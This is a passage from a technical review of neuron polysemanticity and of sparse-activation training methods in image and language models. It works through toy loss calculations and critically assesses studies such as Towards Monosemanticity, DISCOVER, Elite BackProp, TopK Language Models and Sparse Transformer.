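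This kind of sharing requires neurons that can take negative values, so the estimate n²/4m does not apply to a ReLU layer. For 512 features and 1,024 neurons it gives 64, close to the 65 polysemantic neurons that Jermyn and colleagues found. The match is a coincidence, because their count changed with the number of inputs, which does not appear in the estimate.

The monosemanticity ratio would also miss the shared neurons in the linear autoencoder. A neuron with an activation of 1 for one feature and −1 for another has a ratio of 1, because the sum in the denominator leaves out negative activations. Taking absolute values throughout lowers the ratio to 0.5.

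## Why a sparsely firing neuron can still stand for several things

In the linear autoencoder, two features ended up sharing a neuron by chance, because of the starting weights, although sharing did not lower the loss. In a language model, mixing features in a neuron can lower the loss, even if only one neuron fires at a time. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues came to this view in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) after several attempts to train language models with sparse activations, some with a single active neuron per input.

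A layer with only one active neuron has no superposition, because every activation vector lies on a neuron axis. Bricken and colleagues had expected each neuron in such models to respond to one feature, and the loss to be much higher. But individual neurons still responded to several features. They concluded that sparse activations could not make a language model fully monosemantic and turned to sparse autoencoders.

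### Four features and one neuron

Language models train on the cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p over the data, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. Bricken and colleagues use a model with one neuron, which is either on or off, to illustrate the problem. Each input has exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines a different next token.

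If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty when the neuron is on and gives the other three tokens a probability of 1/3 each when it is off. The average loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has two equally likely tokens to choose between, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69.

This is because the loss equals ln 4 minus the entropy of the neuron's state, which measures how much information the neuron gives the output layer. The entropy is 0.56 for a neuron that is on a quarter of the time and 0.69, the maximum, for one that is on half the time. The loss doesn't depend on what the features have in common.

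The effect is larger with 1,000 equally likely features and 100 neurons, exactly one of which fires on each input. When a neuron that fires for g features is active, g tokens remain equally likely, so the loss on that input is ln g. If each neuron fires for ten features, the average loss is ln 10, or about 2.3. If 99 neurons fire for one feature each and the last fires for the other 901, the average loss is 0.901 × ln 901, or about 6.1. Without any neurons, it would be ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

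Yet if the model had to name a single token, it would be right 10% of the time in both arrangements. Cross-entropy is lower with groups of ten because they rule out 990 tokens on every input, while the 99 pure neurons help on only a tenth of inputs.

### Squared error and unequal features

Suppose the loss is instead the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, which is 1 for the right token and 0 for the others. If g features put the layer in the same state, the error on those inputs is 1 − 1/g. Averaged over all inputs, the error is

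1 − (number of states)/(number of features),

whichever features share a state. The single neuron in the first example has two states, on and off, so the error is 0.5 for both arrangements of the four features. A layer of 100 neurons with exactly one firing has 100 states, so the error is 0.9 for both arrangements of the 1,000. The networks of Jermyn and colleagues, which also trained on squared error, likewise reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. But Bricken and colleagues mention later work on more realistic tasks, which suggested that the equal losses were specific to the task Jermyn's team had chosen.

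The best choice can change when feature A is more common than B, C and D, which remain equally common. Under squared error, a neuron that fires only for A is now best, however small the difference in frequency. Under cross-entropy, it is best only if A occurs on more than 40% of inputs.

In the larger example, suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i, roughly as with words in a text. Cross-entropy is lowest when about 20 of the most common features have their own neurons and the other 980 are divided among the remaining 80. The loss is then about 1.0, compared with 2.0 if the 99 most common features each have their own neuron. Under squared error, no arrangement beats giving those 99 features their own neurons by more than 0.001.

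Squared error can favour mixing in other networks, though. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) studied a network that had to compute a sum of squared features, weighted by importance, by adding up the squares of a smaller number of neurons. If the features' kurtosis κ is 3 or less, the most important features get a dimension each and the network ignores the rest. If κ is above 3, features of intermediate importance share dimensions, and the most important of these can be up to (κ − 1)/2 times as important as the least. For features that are zero 90% of the time and otherwise Gaussian, κ is 30, so this ratio can reach 14.5.

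In this network, a feature can have its own dimension without having its own neuron, because rotating the neurons' activations doesn't change the sum of their squares.

### When there are enough neurons

The argument from cross-entropy also depends on having fewer neurons than features. With 1,000 on/off neurons for 1,000 features, one neuron per feature gives a loss of zero, and any neuron that fires for two features raises the loss. With fewer than 1,000 neurons, doubling their number halves the number of features in each group and lowers the loss by ln 2.

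Nobody knows how many neurons a language model would need to give each feature its own. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) assumes that features far outnumber neurons, and that patterns of active features far outnumber features. Bricken and colleagues fitted dictionaries of up to 131,072 features to a layer of 512 neurons, and features kept splitting into finer ones as the dictionaries grew, so there may be no fixed number of features to match.

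A narrow subject should need fewer features. *Sparse Transformer* trained its main model on simple children's stories with the usual next-token cross-entropy loss and 8 of 8,192 neurons active in each layer. The researchers inspected 20 randomly chosen neurons by hand and found a recognisable concept for each, such as loud noises or verbs of planning. Cross-entropy therefore does not prevent neurons from having largely one meaning in a layer that is wide for its data. However, the automated test of these neurons sampled active examples in proportion to activation strength, so it could easily miss a second meaning that activates a neuron only weakly.

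The four-feature example also assumes that every feature predicts a different token. If two features predict the same token, merging them into one neuron doesn't make the predictions worse. When neurons are scarce, the mergers that harm prediction least are therefore between features with similar effects on the output, and someone might reasonably say the resulting neuron has one meaning. The example shows why a neuron might represent several features, but not why those features would be unrelated.

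### Two neurons from sparse language models

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) includes a note by Brian Chen and Chris Olah, presented as preliminary, on the sparse models behind the argument. One neuron in a one-layer model responded mainly to "it's", "and/", and "many of" or "some of". No other neuron fired to distinguish these cases, but the model still made sensible predictions for each because its output layer also read the residual stream, which carried the missing information past the neuron.

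Chen and Olah then trained a model in which the MLP layer's output replaced the residual stream instead of being added to it, which severely limited the model's performance. Even though only one neuron was active per input, they found one that fired weakly for personal pronouns and strongly for the "m" in "diplomacy". When it fired weakly, the model predicted words such as "was" or "said", and when it fired strongly, the model predicted "acy".

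An output layer can distinguish several features by the activation of a single neuron because the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, gives the highest score the largest probability. In one illustration, a neuron's activation x is 1 for feature A, 2 for B and 3 for C, and the scores of the three tokens are x, 3x − 3 and 5x − 8, so a different token scores highest for each feature.

| Activation x | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Probability of the correct token |
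|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 0.72 |

Multiplying all the scores by 100 makes each prediction almost certain.

Graded activations thus remove the loss caused by ambiguity without giving each neuron one meaning. In the example with 1,000 features, each of the 100 neurons could use ten activation levels, one for each of its features. If the score for the feature at level i is 20(ix − i²/2), where x is the neuron's activation, the correct token always scores highest by a wide margin, and the loss falls from 2.3 to almost zero. Graded activations give no such advantage under squared error with a purely linear output and no bias, because all the outputs a neuron can produce lie along one line. For equally common features, the lowest error is then the same as with on/off neurons.

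A neuron can also carry closely related meanings at different activation values. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code, with most weights set to zero and AbsTopK applied to the activations. One neuron was positive after an opening double quote and negative after an opening single quote. Some units took three values, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a list within a list. Each of these could count as several meanings or as one variable with several values.

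A reader of *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* raised a similar doubt about neurons that look mixed. Someone who had never studied thermodynamics might call a neuron that tracks entropy polysemantic, because it responds both to heating and to the mixing of gases. The objection is weaker for the neuron that fired for pronouns and for "diplomacy", because the model predicted unrelated tokens in the two cases.

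The calculation proves that cross-entropy can favour mixed neurons when neurons are scarce and either on or off. Experiments found that trained language models have mixed neurons even when only one neuron is active at a time. The two published neurons differ somewhat from the one in the example, which leaves the model guessing between two tokens. In the trained models, activation strength or the residual stream resolved the ambiguity. Bricken and colleagues write that models often get a lower loss from ambiguous neurons, but they support this with neither losses from the trained models nor a count of mixed neurons. Their general conclusion about language models therefore rests largely on unpublished experiments.

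### Meanings carried by combinations

If k neurons can fire together, the network can give a meaning to each set of active neurons instead of to each neuron. A layer of n neurons has

n! / [k! (n − k)!]

possible sets of k. For 100 neurons, that is 100 sets when k = 1, 4,950 when k = 2 and about 75 million when k = 5. For 8 active neurons out of 8,192, it is about 5 × 10²⁶.

With k = 2, 100 on/off neurons provide enough pairs for each of the same 1,000 exclusive features to have its own, with each neuron used for 20 features. If the output layer gives each feature 10 points for each neuron of its pair that is on, the correct feature scores 20, the 38 features that share one neuron with it score 10, and the other 961 score zero. The cross-entropy is about 0.002, compared with 2.3 for the best on/off code with k = 1. Raising k from 1 to 2 therefore almost eliminates the loss while doubling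 the number of features per neuron. Fewer neurons would also be enough, since 46 neurons provide at least 1,000 pairs and, with k = 3, 20 neurons provide at least 1,000 triples.

The code relies on features not occurring together. If one feature uses neurons 1 and 2 and another uses neurons 3 and 4, an input with both would need four active neurons. A top-2 layer might keep neurons 1 and 3, which could represent a different feature. With one neuron per feature, the same layer can represent any two of 100 features at once. Its 4,950 pairs of neurons can therefore stand either for 4,950 features that never occur together or for every pair of 100 features. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) describes these as competing uses of a network's capacity.

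Representing features by combinations of neurons also limits what the next layer can compute. For example, a later neuron can't fire for both features with pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4} while staying silent for both features with {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Each group uses neurons 1 to 4 once, so the two groups' total inputs are equal whatever the weights, and no threshold can separate them. With one neuron per feature, a later neuron can pick out any set of features that never occur together.

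Networks without a top-k rule do learn to represent features with combinations of neurons. In a toy model with ten features, Elhage and colleagues found that each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons when features were active at most 4% of the time. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports that many features in the early layers of language models are represented by sparse combinations of polysemantic neurons, each of which responds to many unrelated short sequences of text. In the middle layers, single neurons seemed to represent some broader features, such as whether a text is Python code.

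A top-k rule limits how many neurons a combination can use but does not discourage combinations. If there are enough neurons for one per exclusive feature, pure neurons and combinations can both bring the loss close to zero, so minimizing the loss does little to favor pure neurons.

The table compares three codes for representing the 1,000 equally common features in 100 on/off neurons. The cosine is between a feature's direction and the nearest neuron axis, and the correlation is between a feature and a neuron that responds to it.

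| Code | Cross-entropy | Features per neuron | Cosine | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1, 99 pure neurons and one catch-all | 6.1 | 1, or 901 for the catch-all | 1 | 1 for 99 features, 0.01 for the rest |
| k = 1, groups of ten | 2.3 | 10 | 1 | 0.31 |
| k = 2, one pair per feature | 0.002 | 20 | 0.71 | 0.22 |

With groups of ten, the sparsity rule has broken the rotational symmetry and every feature direction lies on a neuron axis, yet each neuron still stands for ten features. A measure based only on directions would give this layer a perfect alignment score. With pairs, the rule still singles out the neuron axes, but the features lie at 45 degrees to them and so aren't aligned either.

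## Image networks trained with competition or activation penalties

Several teams have built winner-take-all layers or activation penalties into image classifiers trained on labelled photographs. Most wanted speed or accuracy rather than interpretable neurons. Nobody has a complete list of the true features in photographs to compare the neurons with, but a few teams examined individual units by looking at the images that activate them or by using another model to name what those images have in common.

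### Competition with random winners

In *DISCOVER*, Panousis and Chatzis (2023) applied local winner-take-all competition to two sizes of DeiT, a transformer for images, and to ResNet-18, a convolutional network. They trained DeiT on ImageNet, about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and ResNet-18 on Places365, a collection of scenes. In DeiT, the competition replaced the activation function of every MLP layer. They divided each layer's neurons into blocks of U competitors without changing the total number of neurons.

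Their version picks each winner at random. If the neurons in a block have values z₁, …, z_U, neuron i wins with probability

exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_U)]

and passes on zᵢ, while the others output zero. Suppose one neuron in a block of 16 has a value of 3 and the others are at zero. It wins only 57% of the time, but with a value of 10 it would win 99.9% of the time. If a feature drives two neurons in the same block equally, only one of them can pass it on, and chance decides which. Within a block, the rule therefore favours giving each feature one strongly responding neuron.

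This pressure does not act between blocks. A layer of 768 neurons in blocks of 16 has 48 winners, one per block, and 16⁴⁸ (about 6 × 10⁵⁷) possible sets of winners, so it can still represent many features by combinations of neurons.

The table gives classification accuracy for each block size tested.

| Network | No competition | U = 2 | U = 4 | U = 8 | U = 12 | U = 16 | U = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
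| DeiT-Tiny | 72.2% | 72.5% | – | 71.7% | – | 71.1% | 70.5% |
| DeiT-Small | 77.0% | 77.3% | – | – | 77.0% | 76.7% | – |
| ResNet-18 | 52.3% | 53.9% | 51.0% | 49.5% | – | – | – |

The share of active neurons is 1/U, so the sparsest network used about 4% of its neurons in each pass. But each prediction averages four passes, and the winners are drawn again for each one, so up to four neurons per block can contribute.

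The DeiT comparison is not fully matched. Panousis and Chatzis trained the competitive versions without several kinds of random image distortion because the distortions hurt their accuracy, although they help ordinary DeiT networks. The two ResNet-18 versions were trained with the same distortions, but the comparisons of individual units use DeiT.

### How far the automatic labels can be trusted

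Panousis and Chatzis labeled the neurons with CLIP-Dissect. This method uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to score how well each test image fits each concept on a list. It then labels each neuron with the concept whose scores most closely follow the neuron's activations across the images.

They then measured how similar the labels in the last MLP layer of DeiT-Tiny were to the names of the ImageNet classes. When they used the same matching rule for both networks, the version with 16 competitors scored higher than the ordinary network on all eight combinations of test images and concept lists, averaging 0.64 compared with 0.62. When they labelled the competitive network with a second matching rule, it scored lower than the ordinary network in three of 16 comparisons.

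The correct label for a hidden neuron is also unclear, because hidden neurons are not assigned classes. A neuron that detects fur perfectly might score poorly because "fur" is not a class name. Each output unit does have a class, and the method found the exact class name for 78.0% of output units in the ordinary network and 78.3% with 16 competitors. But training gives output units their classes whether or not the hidden neurons compete.

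A neuron's label can change with the matching rule and the number of test images. For one image, apparently of a sea turtle, Panousis and Chatzis list the most active neurons of a competitive network under two matching rules. Judging by the activations, two neurons labelled "python" and "doberman" under one rule are labelled "tough/scaly exterior" and "black/tan coloration" under the other. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives an example of a neuron that CLIP-Dissect labelled "python", "sculpture" or "reptiles" as the number of test images varied from 100 to 50,000.

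Competition leaves fewer active neurons to inspect. On one photograph, 757 of the 768 neurons in the ordinary network's last MLP layer were active, compared with 48 in the network with 16 competitors. Part of this gap arises because every non-zero value counts as active, and the ordinary network's activation function, GELU, rarely outputs exactly zero. GELU's minimum is about −0.17, the value of all six weakest neurons listed for that photograph.

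Panousis and Chatzis did not repeat the labelling on rotated activations or on an untrained competitive network. Their results show that a network with strong competition can still have good accuracy, but they are weak evidence that the competition aligned features with neurons.

### L1 penalties for accuracy and speed

*Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011), which helped make the ReLU popular, used an L1 penalty on activations with a coefficient of 0.001. Its classifiers had three hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU neurons. On average, 83% of hidden activations were exactly zero on MNIST digits and 72% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. With random starting weights and no penalty, about half would be zero.

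They also trained 200 networks on MNIST with L1 penalty coefficients from 0 to 0.01. Test error stayed about the same until roughly 85% of activations were zero. One of their arguments for sparsity was that it should disentangle information, since a small change in the input would leave the set of active neurons mostly unchanged. They did not test whether individual neurons matched features, though the 200 networks would have suited such a test well because they differed in sparsity and many had similar accuracy.

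Georgiadis (2018), in *Accelerating Convolutional Neural Networks via Activation Map Compression*, took networks that had finished ordinary training and trained them further with L1 penalties. The aim was to save computation, because hardware can skip multiplications by zero.

| Network, on ImageNet | Non-zero activations | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3, original | 54% | – |
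| Inception-V3, moderate sparsity | 34% | +0.4 |
| Inception-V3, high sparsity | 25% | −6.8 |
| ResNet-34, original | 57% | – |
| ResNet-34, moderate sparsity | 47% | +0.7 |
| ResNet-34, high sparsity | 30% | −5.5 |

The reported speed-ups, such as 1.6 times for Inception-V3 at moderate sparsity, equal the number of non-zero activations before the further training with the penalty divided by the number after it. The baselines are the original networks without any further training, so the small gains in accuracy may come from the extra training rather than the penalty.

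Georgiadis reports no test of individual neurons. Adding the penalty this late also makes it harder to predict whether features will align with neurons. Training has already shaped what the neurons respond to, and the network can lower the penalty by setting weak responses to zero without changing what the strong ones represent. As the example with two features showed, a network may also have to pass through arrangements with a higher penalty before it reaches the aligned one.

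### A few filters for each class

In *Elite BackProp*, Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi designed a penalty specifically to make units interpretable. They applied it to the filters in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 image classifier already trained on ImageNet.

During training, the method keeps a running total of each filter's activation on images of each class. The K filters with the highest totals for a class are its elite, and they incur no penalty on images of that class. Any other filter j adds

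(Dⱼ/D_K) × Aⱼ

to the penalty, where Aⱼ is its average activation on the image, Dⱼ is its total for the class and D_K is the total of the weakest elite filter. This is an L1 penalty whose weights depend on the class. It is heaviest for filters that only just missed the elite. Classes can share elite filters, so a filter for trees can serve both forest roads and streets.

Kasioumis and colleagues tested the result by training a decision tree to imitate the network. The tree's only input for each filter was whether its activation was more than one standard deviation above its mean. The table shows the results for three classes of road scene, with K = 25.

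| Training method | Filters the tree used | Tree's agreement with the network | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added sparsity rule | 44 | 82% | 87% |
| Top-k | 31 | 86% | 89% |
| Penalty towards a low average activation | 19 | 84% | 89% |
| Elite BackProp | 12 | 90% | 89% |

On six animal classes, the tree used 54 filters without a sparsity rule and 26 with Elite BackProp, and the tree's agreement with the network rose from 58% to 73%. The network's accuracy also rose from 86% to 89%, although the network trained with top-k reached 92%.

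This is better evidence about the axes than a count of zeros. The tree examines one filter at a time, so a feature spread over several filters would usually take more steps to detect. But Kasioumis and colleagues did not rotate the activations for comparison, and the penalty uses the class labels to determine which filters may respond, so it comes close to directly rewarding a short description of each class in terms of filters. The comparison with top-k is also uneven, because the version chosen for the road scenes kept 80% of activations and may have discarded very little after a ReLU.

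They also show filters that became more specific during training. One initially responded to trees, roads and cyclists and later only to trees. These are selected examples, so they do not establish how many filters changed this way.

As with other activation penalties, a network can lower this one just by rescaling its weights, so Kasioumis and colleagues recommend weight decay on the next layer. They left weight decay out of the main experiments to keep the methods comparable, and it made no significant difference in preliminary tests.

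### Whether classifiers need selective units

If training a network towards single-meaning neurons made it worse at its task, the task loss would work against any sparsity rule. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested a related property, class selectivity, by changing it directly. They defined a unit's selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its average activation on its favourite class and μ_rest its average on all the other classes. It is 1 for a unit that responds to only one class and 0 for a unit that responds equally to all of them. They added the average selectivity to the loss with a coefficient that either rewarded or penalised it, and trained 20 networks at each setting.

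On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, lowering the average selectivity of a ResNet-18 from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Accuracy returned to its original level at a selectivity of 0.12 and fell further below that. On CIFAR-10, a similar network could lose more than half of its selectivity with no effect on accuracy. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the weakest setting.

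A network might lower its units' selectivity only by rotating the selective directions away from the neuron axes. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the linear combinations of units with the highest selectivity. These combinations also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they hardly changed. Using a measure that ignores rotations, Leavitt and Morcos also found that the penalty had changed the representation itself, so most of the lost selectivity had not just moved to other axes.

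But class selectivity doesn't measure whether a unit has a single meaning. Suppose a unit responds only to fur, and always with the same strength, and fur appears in every image of 100 of the 200 classes and in none of the others. The unit's selectivity is only 0.34, about the average in the unregularised network, even though it has a single meaning. A unit with a selectivity of 1 could also respond to several unrelated things that all occur in the same class.

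Rewarding selectivity also did not make units fire rarely. At a setting that had already reduced accuracy, most units were still active on at least 80% of inputs. The loss of accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the effects of L1 or top-k, and Glorot and colleagues found no such loss over a wide range of sparsity.

Srivastava and colleagues found that classifiers did better when their neurons matched a reference network's. This is compatible with Leavitt and Morcos's result, because networks can share neurons that respond to fur or to curves without any of those neurons favouring one class.

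### Specialised axes without a sparsity rule

In *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, Robinson and Bonner (2025) asked whether an elementwise activation function is necessary for specialised neurons. They compared existing image networks, including transformers whose layers have no activation function at their output, but did not alter the activation functions.

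They used the networks' activations to predict brain scans of one person looking at photographs. After a first fit, they kept only the neurons with the largest coefficients, fitted the model again and measured its accuracy on new data. They did the same after a random rotation, and again using principal components as the axes. If P stands for prediction accuracy with a limited number of axes, their specialisation score is in essence

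(P_neurons − P_random) / (P_components − P_random).

A score of 0 means the neurons are no better than random axes, and a score of 1 means they concentrate the useful information as well as principal components do.

Some networks had specialised neurons and others did not. In some of the transformers, the neurons did about as well as the principal components, even with no activation function at the layer's output. Transformers with the same architecture had more specialised neurons when trained to match images with captions, or without labels, than when trained to classify ImageNet images.

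This rotated baseline makes the study more informative about the axes than the studies of DISCOVER or Elite BackProp. However, the scans came from one person, and the training methods can differ in data as well as in loss. A few coordinates with very large activations, like the outliers in the residual stream of language models, might also produce a high score without each having a clear meaning.

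The experiments by Bird and the results of Robinson and Bonner together suggest that activation functions can produce special axes but are not the only cause. Robinson and Bonner point to optimisers such as Adam as another possible cause. *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models* (2024) cites a finding by Park that fits this explanation. In a small network trained on MNIST, activation sparsity and class selectivity were highest with Adagrad, which, like Adam, adjusts each weight's step size separately. Adam came second and stochastic gradient descent third.

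Some of the interpretable neurons in an image network trained with a sparsity rule might therefore have appeared without the rule. None of the studies of competition or activation penalties in image classifiers described here reports controls like the two dense baselines in *Sparse Transformer*.

### Recent sparse vision models

Some recent work uses top-k rules that do not make units compete. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025) keeps the strongest positions within each filter's map, so filters do not compete with each other. *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (2023) reconstructs images from the neurons that a top-k rule selects and from those it rejects. The reconstructions show what each group encodes, but not what any single neuron encodes.

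A version of CLIP comes closest to a sparsity rule that creates a basis. Ordinary CLIP compares images and captions by the angle between their final activation vectors, so rotating all of these vectors together doesn't change the comparison. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) proves that the same holds for any loss that depends only on such pairwise similarities or distances. Requiring non-negative activations rules out most of these rotations, because they would make some activations negative.

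In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) added a ReLU to this final layer and widened it 72-fold, to 55,296 neurons. Only 0.66% of the neurons were active on a typical input. The sparse model averaged 75.6% accuracy on six image classification benchmarks, compared with 75.1% for a dense model, but was worse at matching photographs with their captions. In smaller experiments, widening the layer without a ReLU left every neuron active. An L1 penalty and a top-k rule both gave lower accuracy than the ReLU alone, which Qin and colleagues attribute to both methods making activations sparse too early in training.

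They used the original CLIP model to measure how similar the images that activate each neuron are to one another. The average similarity was 0.55 on ImageNet, compared with a baseline of 0.49 for the dataset. They compared this score with those of sparse autoencoders but not with that of the dense model or a rotated version of it. The dense model is needed as a control because the optimiser may already have given its axes some advantage. Only the amount by which the sparse model's score exceeds the dense model's could be due to the ReLU and the extra width.

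## Language models trained with sparse activations

Enforcing sparse activations in a transformer's MLP layers strengthens an existing privileged basis, while enforcing them in the residual stream largely creates one.

### Softmax linear units

An early attempt in the MLP layers dates from 2022, when Elhage and colleagues replaced the usual activation function with one they called the softmax linear unit, or SoLU. If x is the vector of values entering the layer's activation function, neuron i outputs

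xᵢ exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ).

This is a soft form of winner-take-all competition, because a large value shrinks the outputs of the other neurons without setting them to zero. With four neurons, the input (4, 0, 0, 0) gives about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). The input (2, 2, 2, 2) also has length 4, but its output, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), has length 1. A feature therefore keeps most of its strength if it lies along a neuron axis but loses most of it if it is spread over many neurons.

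With this change alone, models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues restored the lost performance by adding layer normalisation after the activation function. They trained models with up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, and each performed like an ordinary model within 5% of its size.

The normalisation also undoes much of the competition between neurons. It subtracts the mean of the activation vector and rescales the result to a fixed length, so dividing by the softmax's denominator no longer affects the output. In a layer of eight neurons, the SoLU turns the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0) into vectors of length about 3.5 and 0.9, but the normalisation makes them equally long.

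The team then rated neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each of five model sizes, they took 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one, and spent a minute or two per neuron reading text excerpts that activated it strongly. A neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60% of SoLU neurons were interpretable, compared with about 35% of ordinary ones. With 64 layers, the shares were 42% and 33%, a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be chance. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but no SoLU scored about halfway between the other two, so competition may not explain the whole gain.

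These ratings covered only strong activations. One of the researchers also sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially as descriptions of body parts. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the normalisation than before it. The sorting was informal and not blind, but the result fits what the normalisation does to features spread across many neurons. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the SoLU makes such features too weak to notice, and that the normalisation scales them back up when no aligned feature is active. Anyone who inspected the neurons before the normalisation could miss these features entirely. The team later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest examples.

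### Top-k in the residual stream

*TopK Language Models* describes models that apply a top-k rule to the output of every layer except the last two. For each token, the rule keeps the 64 largest of 1,024 or 2,048 hidden values. During the first 20% of training, the model multiplies the other values by a factor α that falls steadily from 1 to 0. For example, with k = 1 and α = 0.3, (5, 2) becomes (5, 0.6).

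The next table compares 24-layer models trained on about 20 billion tokens of web text. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so lower is better. The other rows give accuracy, with the score expected from guessing in brackets.

| Measure | Dense, width 1,024 | Top-k, width 1,024 | Dense, width 2,048 | Top-k, width 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation perplexity | 11.76 | 14.96 | 9.33 | 11.63 |
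| ARC-Easy (25%) | 56.3% | 30.5% | 64.1% | 32.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (25%) | 24.1% | 22.6% | 29.5% | 21.4% |
| HellaSwag (25%) | 32.1% | 26.0% | 37.5% | 27.9% |
| OpenBookQA (25%) | 21.8% | 23.6% | 25.4% | 27.8% |
| WinoGrande (50%) | 48.9% | 49.6% | 53.2% | 52.3% |
| LAMBADA | 31.6% | 33.3% | 38.8% | 35.1% |

The paper's own figures contradict its claim that the task accuracies are "largely on par" with those of the dense models. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the wider model loses about half its accuracy and scores not far above guessing. The top-k models do about as well as the dense models on OpenBookQA and WinoGrande, but both are close to guessing on those tasks. Only the results on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, give the claim real support.

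The top-k rule also raises perplexity substantially. At widths of 1,024 and 2,048, the 24-layer top-k model had higher perplexity than a dense model with only eight layers, which scored 14.67 and 11.22 respectively. Doubling the top-k model's width roughly offsets this increase.

In eight-layer models of width 1,024, raising k from 64 to 512, which keeps half the values, lowered perplexity only from 16.13 to 15.81. Ranking by signed value may be part of the reason. If the values in the residual stream are spread evenly around zero, keeping the larger half discards nearly all the negative values and half the vector's squared length. AbsTopK, which ranks by absolute value, would discard only about 7% of the squared length. The paper's task accuracies for each k are unreliable because the row for k = 128 repeats the dense model's scores on all six tasks.

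As evidence of specialised neurons, the paper reports token entropy of about 8 to 9.5 in most layers of the dense models and 6 to 7 in the top-k layers. It does not control for sparsity, although rare firing alone lowers this measure, as in the random top-k layer. With 64 active neurons out of 1,024, a typical neuron responds to one token in 16 instead of half of them, which lowers its entropy by about log 8 (2.1 with natural logarithms, or 3 in bits). The reported drop is about the same size. The wider model had even lower entropy, but with k fixed at 64 its neurons also fire half as often on average. Entropy rose again in the last two layers, which have no top-k rule.

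A second measure, semantic entropy, fell from about 4.3 to between 3.0 and 3.7. It measures how widely pairwise similarity varies among the tokens that activate a neuron most. A low value does not necessarily mean that the tokens are related, because ten unrelated words whose similarities are all near zero could score as low as ten synonyms. A neuron with fewer strongly activating tokens also has fewer pairs whose similarities can vary.

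The evidence from a single neuron is more persuasive. Neuron 894 responded selectively to the token "work", at first only in the lower layers and later in training in nearly all of them. Adding a constant to it in layer 22 changed the model's continuation of "Once upon a time" into a passage about a power plant, a project and an engine, so the neuron affects the output in roughly the expected way. However, the team chose this neuron for its low semantic entropy and did not test the effect of adding a random vector of the same length.

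### Top-k in the MLP layers

A top-k rule in the MLP layers leaves the residual stream dense, so information can still pass around the sparse neurons. *Sparse Transformer* trained 35 models of this kind on children's stories, one for each combination of seven widths and five settings of k, including no limit. If M is the number of MLP neurons per layer divided by the width of the residual stream, the validation loss was roughly proportional to

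M^(−0.038) × k^(−0.015).

Lowering k from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide offsets the increase. Matching a dense model, which has no limit on active neurons, takes a larger increase in width. The main model, with 8,192 neurons per layer and k = 8, only matched the loss of a dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer. Doubling the main model's width also raised the share of dead neurons from 3.5% to 23%, even though the team regularly reset inactive neurons.

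The main model's neurons scored far better than those of either dense baseline on the automated test of explanations. But the team scored no other sparse model, so it is unclear whether the score keeps rising as k falls or peaks at an intermediate value. The team has released all 35 models, so others could test this. All of them started from the same random seed, so the variation between runs is also unknown.

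The team's displays for the 20 neurons inspected by hand include weak activations as well as strong ones. One neuron in the last layer responds to "made sure", as in "from that day on, she made sure", and its weaker activations are mostly on the same phrase. Another fires most strongly on the colon or dash before a surprising sight, as in "something they had never seen before:". It also fires, at a tenth of its peak strength, on "that" in a sentence about hearing that a prince was tired. The description of this second neuron fits its strong activations well, but a reader could not have predicted the weak one from it.

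To find out which neurons the model uses, the team set all but a small group of MLP neurons to zero and measured the probability of the correct next word. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons preserved 95% of the probability of "eat". Removing only those 11 cut the probability to a fifth, while removing 11 random neurons hardly changed it. Across 16 prompts, 15 needed at most 50 neurons to reach 95%, and the median was 12. Some of these groups were sufficient but not necessary. For a prompt ending in "mirror", three neurons were enough, but removing them left 90% of the probability, so other neurons must carry the same information.

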